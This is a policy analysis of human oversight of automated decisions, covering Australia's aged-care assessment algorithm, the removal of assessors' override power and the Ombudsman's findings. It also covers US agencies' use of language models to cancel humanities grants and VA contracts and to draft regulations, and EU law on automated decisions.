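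The algorithm does not use everything the assessor records. Officials told a Senate committee on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*) that notes in free-text boxes help the assessor write a support plan but do not enter the calculation (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*). Suppose a woman with Parkinson's disease copes at home because a neighbour helps her into bed each night, and the neighbour is about to move away. The assessor can write this down, but if none of the tool's fixed answers captures it, the woman will get the same level as if the neighbour were staying.

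### Who decides

The legal decision-maker is an assessment delegate, not the assessor, though both work in the assessment organisation. The delegate approves a person's access to services under section 65 of the Act and decides the funding level under section 78. The funding decision must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Aged Care Rules. The department interprets section 81-10 of the Rules as allowing only the ongoing level that the algorithm produces.

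| Who | Task | Power over the level of ongoing home support |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Interviews the person, enters the answers, runs the algorithm and writes a support plan | Chooses the answers but must accept the result |
| Assessment delegate | Checks the assessment and formally decides | Can request correction of an error within 42 days but can't substitute another level |
| Department, on review | Reconsiders the decision if the person asks within 28 days | Can change the decision, but under the same Rules |
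| Government | Sets the Rules and the formula | Can change either |

Senator David Pocock asked at the hearing what a delegate was for if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the delegate checked that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. Atkinson added that "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the record accurately represents the person.

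On this account, staff are responsible for the description of the person, and the government is responsible for the level of support that follows from it. This division would be clear if the decision notice explained it. But the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing still treats the level as the delegate's decision and limits who can approve it. Its *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) allows delegates without clinical responsibilities to approve only entry-level home support, assistive technology and home modifications. A clinical delegate has to approve the higher levels but can't use clinical knowledge to change them.

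### How staff lost the override

The department began prototyping the tool in 2020. Two years later, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people and could override the tool's result. The department launched a live trial in April 2023. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 assessments, mainly to give the department data for refining its classification system.

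The department then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were fit for this purpose. Taylor Fry's review left the role of the human decision-maker open. The consultants understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it, and would use the results to help decide how far a person kept final responsibility for funding. Their opinion was mainly about data for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining the money, and they thought it prudent for any new system to run that way for a time. Their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

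The government may have decided to end overrides before the department had much experience of the tool in ordinary use. According to The Medical Republic's report of the Senate hearing, the decision was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government delivered in May 2024, but the answers it quotes are less definite. Greg Pugh, a senior official, linked that budget to the decision to use an algorithm, but said of the override only that its removal was "made by government". Taylor Fry's review gives 1 July 2024 as the planned start date for the new classification framework, so a decision made before the budget could not have drawn on experience gained after that date.

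For more than a year afterwards, the published guidance still relied on staff judgement. Under Home Care Packages, the programme that Support at Home replaced, assessors could consult a reference framework when recommending a package level. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Guidance Framework for Home Care Package Level User Guide* (2024) states that this framework "does not replace clinical judgement". In May 2025 the department issued a guide to prepare the workforce for the new system. HelloCare reports that the guide explicitly allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results and encouraged them to consider the older person's goals.

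By October 2025 officials were working out what to tell staff about overrides, and on 14 October one of them circulated an agreed set of points. Five days later, with the launch less than two weeks away, an official commenting on example scenarios warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". This presumably meant the question of whether anyone had legal authority to depart from the algorithm. The department withheld most of the exchange, citing legal privilege and internal deliberation, so we can't tell whether lawyers had just discovered that the new Rules barred overrides or were working through the effects of an earlier decision.

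The department scheduled the new manual, version 8.1, for release on 31 October, the day before the launch. The manual limited overrides to short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, and to residential care. Assessors were not to use them to move someone between ongoing levels, for example from Support at Home level 3 to level 4. In guidance from that month, the department told staff that the manual replaced the previous guide to the new Act, which they should no longer refer to (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2025).

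The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* dates the ban on overrides to between May and 1 November 2025, but the evidence at the Senate hearing points to a decision before the May 2024 budget. Both could be true if the government decided during the budget process and told staff much later. In either case, many assessors would have learned of the restriction only when it was about to take effect.

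In its talking points for assessment organisations, the department said it had "clarified" when staff could override the tool. In fact, it had withdrawn a permission that its own guide had given in May. The department also prepared an answer to a question that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The answer was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors used their clinical judgement when completing the tool, and that the department would monitor the results.

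The override function stayed in the software because staff still need it for the permitted cases. The system prompts assessors who use it to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and, as part of managing its contracts with assessment organisations, to raise with them any that broke the guidance, although it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. An assessor who uses the override to help a client may therefore cause trouble between her employer and its funder.

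### What the 22,002 assessments tested

The government and its critics disagree about whether the algorithm was tested before the launch. The department cites the 22,002 assessments as evidence that it was. Aged Care Guide, an information service for older people, reports that officials conceded in a Senate hearing that the algorithm was never trialled before rollout. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* adds that there was no consultation on the final version.

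The two sides appear to mean different things by a trial. In 2023 assessors tried out the questions, and the department used their answers to develop the classification system. Data used to build a formula can't also show that the finished formula works. To test the formula, the department would have needed to apply it to new people and compare the results with a separate judgement of their needs. Taylor Fry's work was not such a test, because it covered the data and not the modelling. It also urged the department to validate the data further before proceeding, and not to rely solely on the firm's opinion.

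The trial collected little data on some measures. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression in old age. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for using them. Assessors also made very little use of the memory and thinking tests, which included the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, until the department reminded them halfway through the trial that the tests were important. The department later prepared an answer saying that staff could not override the result for First Nations people and advising assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

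An article published by Aged Care Insite argues that the tool may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs, and may give people systematically less funding than experts would. The thin data on cognition make this plausible but do not establish it. The article also warns that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because few people take all 11 tests and errors in different directions can cancel out. The important measure is how often the final level is wrong, and the article notes that there are no studies of how well such assessments predict the services people use and how they fare.

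The department may already hold the data to test the formula. It says that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. That year, clinicians still recommended Home Care Package levels and were not yet bound by the algorithm's result. The department could run the current formula on the answers from those assessments, see where it gives less help than the clinician recommended, and ask independent clinicians to review a random sample of the disagreements. The comparison would be imperfect because the old programme had four levels and the new one has eight, but the public would still learn more about the formula from it than from the size of the 2023 trial.

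### The case for using one formula

The government's reasons for ending overrides deserve consideration. Pugh told the Senate committee that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs often received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20–25% of Home Care Packages at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. Pugh also said that some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

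Populations differ, but a difference that large is hard to explain by health alone. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave a package unspent when no care worker is available nearby. The stronger argument is about fairness between people who can't see each other's files. Funding is limited, as the department stresses, so a generous assessor or a persistent family may leave less for others with the same needs. A formula that nobody can override removes the advantage of having either.

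Assessors can still reach different results, because they choose the answers that go into the formula. Pugh told the committee that assessors conducted around 24% of assessments by telephone. An assessor on the telephone can't watch someone get out of a chair, and may record fewer difficulties than a colleague who visits. Two people with the same needs could then get different levels from the same formula, with no record of an override to investigate.

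The government could also have pursued consistency without a ban, by requiring written reasons for overrides, publishing override rates for each region and organisation, and having other clinicians check a sample. This would have cost more, and pressure for extra funding might have pushed levels upwards over time. Spain accepts a similar upward pressure by letting officers raise a risk level but not lower it. Australia did not give staff even a one-way override for ongoing home support, so it avoids that pressure, but assessors cannot raise the level of someone the formula has placed too low.

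### Responsibility without the power to change the result

On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care", an allusion to Robodebt (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). The minister said that the algorithm did not replace assessors (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026). Workers disputed this. He was right that assessors still conduct the interviews, but they had lost the authority to override the algorithm's result when they thought it was wrong.

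The department responded similarly when the Guardian reported complaints that the tool was producing "cruel" and "inhumane" results. A spokesperson said the algorithm relied on assessors first documenting their advice in the tool, and that assessors still played a critical role. The Medical Republic took this to mean that the department was blaming assessors for errors they were not allowed to correct. The department did not say so outright, but Pugh made much the same point at the Senate hearing when he said the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it".

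That is true, and it explains some wrong results. If an assessor misses a woman's memory loss, the algorithm can't take it into account. Ryan replied that the assessor's input might be right while the output was "entirely wrong". This could happen if the formula gives too little weight to memory loss, or if an important fact fits only in a free-text box. Blaming the input would then direct attention to the assessor, who described the client correctly.

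The department could separate the two kinds of error in disputed cases by having a second assessor, who had not seen the first answers, interview the person again and run the tool. If the two sets of answers differed and produced different levels, the problem would probably lie in the assessment. If the answers matched and clinicians still thought the level unsafe, the problem would probably lie in the formula or the questions. Reassessment takes time, so it would suit a sample of complaints better than all of them.

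The department has instead given staff more control over the input, through a function that lets assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment. Sector experts called this a "workaround", according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Assessors need a way to correct honest mistakes, but an assessor who believes that a client has received too little now has a reason to recheck every borderline answer, looking only for changes that would raise the level.

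If Australian assessors adjust their answers until the level seems right, as Polish job-centre clerks could with their questionnaire, they could also distort the evidence about the tool. The department has said it will monitor outcomes and use them to refine the algorithm. But the adjusted records would overstate people's needs and make the formula appear to serve them well. If assessors could instead override the result and record a reason, the department could learn where the formula was failing.

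### What follows from fixed rules

The department insists that the IAT is a rule-based process, not artificial intelligence. The distinction matters in some respects. The formula does not learn from new cases, so the same answers produce the same level until someone changes the rules. Anyone with the whole formula could recalculate a person's result and find which answer lowered it. An error in the formula would affect everyone who gave the same answers, but the government can't attribute it to a system that nobody understands, because people wrote or approved the rules.

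These advantages depend on access to the formula. The Rules set out its first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, in which the weight given to each factor comes from statistical analysis of past cases. An official acknowledged in October 2025 that the Rules do not specify these equations. The same official wrote that the algorithm "is not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. That was true for people inside the department, but an older person could not have worked out her own level from the Act and the Rules.

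The missing equations could also raise a legal question, because a delegate must decide in accordance with the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. Other provisions may cover the third layer. But the question matters, since Poland's profiling scheme failed in court partly because the government had put its rules in the wrong legal instrument.

Assessors still need an override when the rules are fixed, because a rule-maker has to decide in advance which facts matter, and some people will always have relevant circumstances that the rules leave out. Lipsky gave this as one reason frontline discretion persists. Without an override, an assessor who meets such a person may have no lawful way to act on what she has seen, even if she understands the formula perfectly.

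### What complaints and reviews can show

Applicants can ask the department to reconsider the decision. Between 1 November 2025 and the April hearing, the department registered around 800 requests to review assessment organisations' decisions. It had finalised 181 by the hearing and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. Aged Care Guide gives another set of outcomes, in which reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

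The second set adds up to 541 requests. Reviewers changed the decision in 24% of these, and in 59% of the 224 where they either affirmed or changed it. The 181 finalised reviews may also have included withdrawn and invalid requests, so the rise from 13% to 59% does not show that decisions got worse. Because the reviews cover a range of assessment decisions, the figures do not give the share of funding levels that were wrong.

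People who seek a review are also unlikely to be typical. Some frail people with poor results will not manage to write to the department within 28 days, and people who are content with too low a level will not ask for a review. The large number of withdrawals is hard to interpret without the reasons, since some applicants may have died, given up or received a new assessment.

Reviewers face the same limit as delegates if they have to apply the same Rules. They can correct an answer the assessor got wrong, which may explain many of the changed decisions. But if every answer is right and the level is still inadequate, a review is of little use unless the reviewer has some power the delegate lacks. The department told assessors that dissatisfied clients could seek reconsideration, but that advice left unclear what a reviewer could do about the formula.

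The department's records do not show how often staff disagree with the tool. Officials at the April hearing could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result. A low number would have been weak evidence of agreement, since delegates have little reason to record an objection that can't change anything. If assessors entered a level before running the algorithm, the department could see where clinicians' judgements differ from the formula's results, and it could keep its single formula while doing so.

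### What the Ombudsman found

In September 2025, shortly before the launch, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* used one man's visa dealings with the Department of Home Affairs to argue that agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. The following month, the health department told assessors to accept the algorithm's level for ongoing home support.

In April 2026 the Ombudsman began to investigate the aged-care tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports critics' objection that the office was looking only at complaints and not at the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) welcomes the investigation and calls human oversight, transparency and review essential.

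The Ombudsman published its findings on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the office found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

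The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was to give people a way to challenge automated decisions, explain those decisions in plain language, and publish the rules and algorithms behind them. The second was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

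The critics who had worried about the investigation's scope were partly right. The Ombudsman examined the tool and the law around it, but did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore does not mean that the formula is usually wrong. However, the Ombudsman rejected the department's reliance on its trials and consultations, because they had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

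The Ombudsman's main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The Ombudsman can ask for a response to its recommendations but can't impose them. The department therefore had to answer to the Ombudsman, but any change in the law was up to the government and parliament.

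### Parliament and the route due in January 2027

The Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override, against the votes of the governing Labor Party. The bill, introduced by Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, would let qualified assessors step in when the tool seemed to have missed what an older person needed. Rae then promised human oversight of contested decisions, with consultation over the winter, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026). The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it. Labor later moved to shut down debate on the bill (Aged Care Insite, 2026). When the Ombudsman's report appeared in October, the law still gave staff no power to change a level.

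The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee was more cautious. On 23 June 2026 it recommended keeping the Commonwealth Home Support Programme separate from Support at Home and extending its funding for three years (Eden, Mathiessen and Kneipp, 2026, *Senate recommends CHSP remain separate from Support at Home*). This would allow time to evaluate the new programme before more people depended on it. The reporting date for the committee's separate inquiry into Support at Home as a whole is 24 November 2026 (Senate Community Affairs References Committee, *Support at Home Program*). The Inspector-General of Aged Care's submission to that inquiry, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), argues for a "preventive reset" of the programme.

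The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the algorithms set funding levels and priority. It plans to publish the report and table it in parliament in the first half of 2027.

How much the new route restores will depend on who can start a review and what the reviewer may change. If an assessor can refer a case herself, she can act on a disagreement while she still remembers the interview. If the older person has to apply, the route will mostly help people who have the energy to do so or a determined relative to help them. If the reviewer cannot set aside a level that the formula calculated correctly, the woman whose neighbour is moving away will have her answers checked again but receive the same amount of help.

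## Language models in US federal agencies: when the system drafts the options

Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, can process free text, unlike Australia's aged-care algorithm, which does not use what assessors type into a free-text box. They can condense a file to a page, list the agency's options and write the letter explaining the decision, all of which officials still do themselves when they use a risk score.

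If the caseworker handling the housing benefit claim that arrived five weeks late sees only a score, she still has to read the file and write her own reasons. A language model might instead give her a summary wrongly stating that the claimant did not explain the delay, because the model never received the scanned hospital letter. Below the summary are two options, refusing the claim or paying from the day the form came in, and a draft refusal letter. Backdating is already missing from the options when she starts to think about the case. She may correct a date in the letter and rewrite half of it, and anyone who counts her edits will think she reviewed the case actively.

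Having to write the reasons used to be some protection against this, because an official who tries to explain a refusal in her own words may find that she can't. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that US law requires agencies to explain their reasoning cogently in writing, which takes time, and that language models can quickly produce convincing prose even on technical subjects. A court may then receive a document that appears to reflect deliberation that never took place.

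### Humanities grants and a one-line question

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, ended abruptly. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

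President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, then took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

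Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

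Almost any project about people's history or culture relates to diversity in some way, so the question made a yes likely. The table lists four of the projects that ChatGPT classified as DEI, with paraphrases of the reasons it gave.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| An edition of all surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concert broadcasts, 1958–1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
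| Restoration of the oldest building in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | The industry influenced local officials and waste management |

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a person who reviews a system's output at the end of the process sees only what earlier choices have shaped. In this case, one of those choices was to include the phrase "at all" in the prompt. Bovens and Zouridis found that discretion moved to the designers of large computer systems, but here much of it moved to the one man who wrote the prompt.

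We don't know how long Fox and Cavanaugh spent reviewing the answers. Fox carried out most of the terminations on 2 April, about three weeks after the two men first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. McMahon found no evidence that either man meaningfully checked whether a reason made sense. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, objected without knowing that ChatGPT had written the reasons. In an email on 1 April, he told Fox that grants should continue where the stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom with his permission and sent them from an address outside NEH. McDonald showed no sign of automation bias, and in later testimony he readily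 picked out reasons that made no sense. He was as powerless as an Australian assessment delegate, although in his case the law still gave the head of the agency authority over grants.

ChatGPT probably did more to supply reasons for cancelling grants than to decide which ones survived. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because it had labelled them as DEI, but DOGE's cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years were kept. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore can't have protected many grants. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

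In court, the government suggested that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the government to a lawyer who blames software for citing cases that don't exist. McDonald claimed he had made the final decisions, but his own email contradicted this. In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The plaintiffs would probably have won on the same grounds even if Fox had judged every description himself, so the ruling does not settle how carefully an agency must check a model's output.

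ChatGPT's role became known only after a court order. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its full record of the decision, and none mentioned AI. After McMahon ordered another search, the government produced about 3,700 more, including Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers. An official who skims a description and dislikes it, without using a model, leaves no such record. Language models can therefore make it easier to find out how an agency reached a decision, if the agency keeps the prompts and outputs and a court can obtain them.

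### Veterans Affairs contracts and the first 2,500 words

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs about 170 hospitals for former members of the armed forces. A DOGE tool listed VA contracts that might be worth cancelling, and VA employees reviewed the list. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the tool's code and the contracts it had flagged.

An executive order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE with no background in health care or government, started on 17 March. The next day he finished a first version of a tool that used a language model to mark contracts as "MUNCHABLE" if VA could supposedly do without them.

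A second ProPublica article examines the tool's instructions. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words, and Lavingia said he had to use an older model because VA already had a contract for it. The model first extracted details such as the contract's value, then classified the contract as munchable or not. The instructions were to spare direct patient care and flag work that VA staff could easily do themselves, but they left important terms such as "core medical/benefits" undefined. The model put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

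One contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model found none of the details it was supposed to extract and labelled every field "not found", but it still flagged the contract. The stated reason was that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The model had read only the first few pages, and a person who found nothing useful there would presumably have kept reading.

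Lavingia thought someone at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that all the instructions added to correct past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, and none protected contracts it had flagged by mistake. ICE similarly adjusted its detention tool to suit its staff, though its changes sometimes favoured release.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put these at the top of the list he gave VA employees, and said that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times. VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total when ProPublica published its findings, so at least 1,400 of the flagged ones were still in place. VA staff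 may have been rejecting bad recommendations, or they may not have finished. ProPublica confirmed at least two dozen cancellations from the list, including a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research.

VA has not said how long its staff spent on each contract. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and an internal email limited each defense to 255 characters. It is unclear whether those limits applied to the tool's list. If they did, an employee could have written that the lifts protect patients, but would have had little room to explain why VA could not maintain them itself during a hiring freeze.

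Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Lavingia, the tool's author, said he would never recommend that someone "run my code and do what it says". VA and Lavingia therefore both relied on the staff's review, VA to justify using the tool and Lavingia to excuse its mistakes, but outsiders could not examine that review. VA did not disclose AI's role in choosing contracts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, although Lavingia had posted a version of his code online. Two senators later asked VA's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported.

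### Drafting transport rules in 20 minutes

The process for making federal regulations offers more protection against a hasty decision, at least in principle. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule with its reasons, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. A court can overturn the rule if the agency's reasoning is inadequate.

In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Gemini could help write such rules, according to ProPublica. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and another employee got the impression that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product". At a meeting the following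 month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "We want good enough," according to meeting notes. He said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could be ready for White House review within 30 days.

Proofreading a draft is much better at catching errors in the text than at catching missing options. Suppose a draft rule to prevent freight-train derailments requires an annual inspection of every wheel bearing. A careful lawyer can check the legal citations and the cost estimate, but nothing in the draft prompts her to ask whether heat sensors along the track would prevent more accidents. If she had started from scratch, she would have had to decide what kind of rule to write, and might have asked an engineer.

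There is little evidence so far to judge the plan by. A staff member said the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, but the rule was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it, and nobody has had to defend the draft in court. The department did not answer ProPublica's questions. Two technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was as far ahead as Zerzan claimed, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

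Agencies also use AI to analyze public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by category and sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). This could save a lot of reading, but a comment is often useful for the reason it gives. An engineer who likes the inspection rule but warns that the test doesn't work in freezing weather might be counted simply as a supporter. If nobody reads further, the agency will miss the warning and may later have to explain to a judge why it never responded.

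Other tools help agencies choose which rules to review. The Treasury has reported one that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The federal housing department and the consumer-finance regulator have used a deregulation tool called SweetREX. The Center for Progressive Reform warns that when private contractors build such systems, quick commercial purchasing may conflict with the openness that rulemaking requires. Democracy Forward has sued for records on the use of AI in deregulation after the government acknowledged its requests but did not provide the records.

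An article in Tech Policy Press about the grants ruling suggests that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. Sorting comments could meet that standard, because staff can read a random sample and count the mistakes. Checking a draft for missing options is much harder, because the reviewer has to think of them herself.

### When there are too few people to check

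Since Trump returned to office, the Department of Transportation has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Having fewer staff leaves less time to review each rule, and so does faster drafting if an agency uses it to start more rules. A hypothetical office with 6,000 working hours a year and 12 rules can spend 500 hours on each. If it loses a tenth of its staff and uses Gemini to start 60 rules, it can spend only 90 hours on each, but it may still report that a person reviewed every draft.

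Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference on 21 October 2026 that having a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff. He said the tools should have as few privileges and as small a role as possible. They should run without a person only where the agency has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and keeps a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal network and the outside world. He also wanted continuous monitoring.

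These are sensible precautions for network security, which is Rojas's field. They limit the damage a faulty or hijacked program can do, but they would not detect a bad refusal letter written by a program with very few privileges. Rojas was giving his own view and did not mention decisions about benefits or grants, so it would be unfair to read his remark as a plan to automate them.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same conference for keeping people in the loop. He called the security threat from AI real, and said that someone who gives a child a gun is still responsible for the consequences. Both men can be right, because an agency can remain responsible for a system that it no longer has the staff to check. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes Phogat's agency, has cited human review as a reason why some of its AI tools need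 fewer safeguards, but that argument depends on having enough people to do the reviewing.

### What is known about benefits and harms

Agencies mostly describe the benefits as time saved. Will reports that Gray Barrett, an official who helps State Department staff use AI, estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. That is 5% of a 40-hour week, a useful but modest gain. In a 2025 proposal to repeal half of all federal regulations, DOGE promised to save 93% of the hours worked. Barrett's job is to encourage AI use, and DOGE was promoting its proposal. Neither figure measures whether decisions got better or worse.

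Language models could also lead officials to consider more options. Another post on Notice & Comment mentions hopes that AI will strengthen regulators' technical capacity and make it easier for the public to take part. A rule-writer could draft her own proposal and then ask a model for the best objections, or for alternatives she has missed. The risk score in one of the Colorado child-protection trials seems to have helped teams in a similar way.

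It may matter whether people think before or after they get help. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) summarises experiments in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. People who had come to rely on a system were worse at noticing when it later made errors, even obvious ones. The article gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to tell how much this would matter in an office. Spatola also found that advice from human experts still influenced people more than advice from algorithms.

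Very little of this has been measured inside the federal government. For the grants, the contracts and the transport rules, no published figures show how long reviewers spent on each output, how often they added an option the model had left out, or what they would have proposed without the model. It is also unclear whether agencies' proposals are becoming more alike because staff use the same few models.

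The Department of Transportation could test this inexpensively. It could give a group of rule-writers the same problem and have a random half list their options before opening Gemini's draft and the other half afterwards. Outside engineers could then judge which options would work. The comparison would show whether reading the draft first led people to think of fewer good options, and whether it made their lists more alike. The department would do best to run the test soon, while it still employs people who learned to write rules without a model.

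## Laws that require a human decision-maker

When critics questioned their tools, the Home Office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Veterans Affairs all replied that staff make or review the decisions. Many laws encourage that reply, because they put strict conditions on decisions a computer makes alone and few or none on decisions in which a person takes part. The effect of these laws therefore depends on what counts as taking part. If a signature is enough, the law treats a Polish clerk who had no time to consider a profile the same as a Colorado team that debated a report before opening its score.

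### When a score counts as the decision in the EU

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess a person's behaviour. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has applied a broader version of this rule since 2018. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), it covers any decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of a social benefit. An organisation may make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. If the decision rests on consent or a contract, Article 22 itself entitles the person to obtain human intervention, to give her view and to contest the decision. Public bodies will mostly rely on legal authorisation, in which case her protection depends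 on the authorising law.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, this could let an agency avoid the article by having an employee click "accept" on each recommendation. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2017 by issuing guidelines that require human involvement to be meaningful rather than token. But regulators still have to determine which reviews are token, and an agency's files may not show this.

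On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores banks use when they decide whether to lend. The ruling is the closest EU law comes to a test of whether a score has narrowed the decision-maker's choices, because it depends on what shaped the outcome and not on who signed the decision. The scorer and the lender were separate companies, so courts may still have to settle how the ruling applies to an agency that scores cases for its own caseworkers.

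They will also need a way to show that an official draws strongly on a score. A low override rate is too ambiguous to show this. Better evidence would come from a software change that alters the score while the facts of the cases stay the same. If decisions change too, the score was influencing them. Releases from US immigration detention fell by about half after such a change.

The GDPR also requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to a regulator or court. In May 2025, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met this standard.

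These rights help people much less if the regulator accepts that a person made the decision. An agency that adds a weak reviewer may then avoid both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain them.

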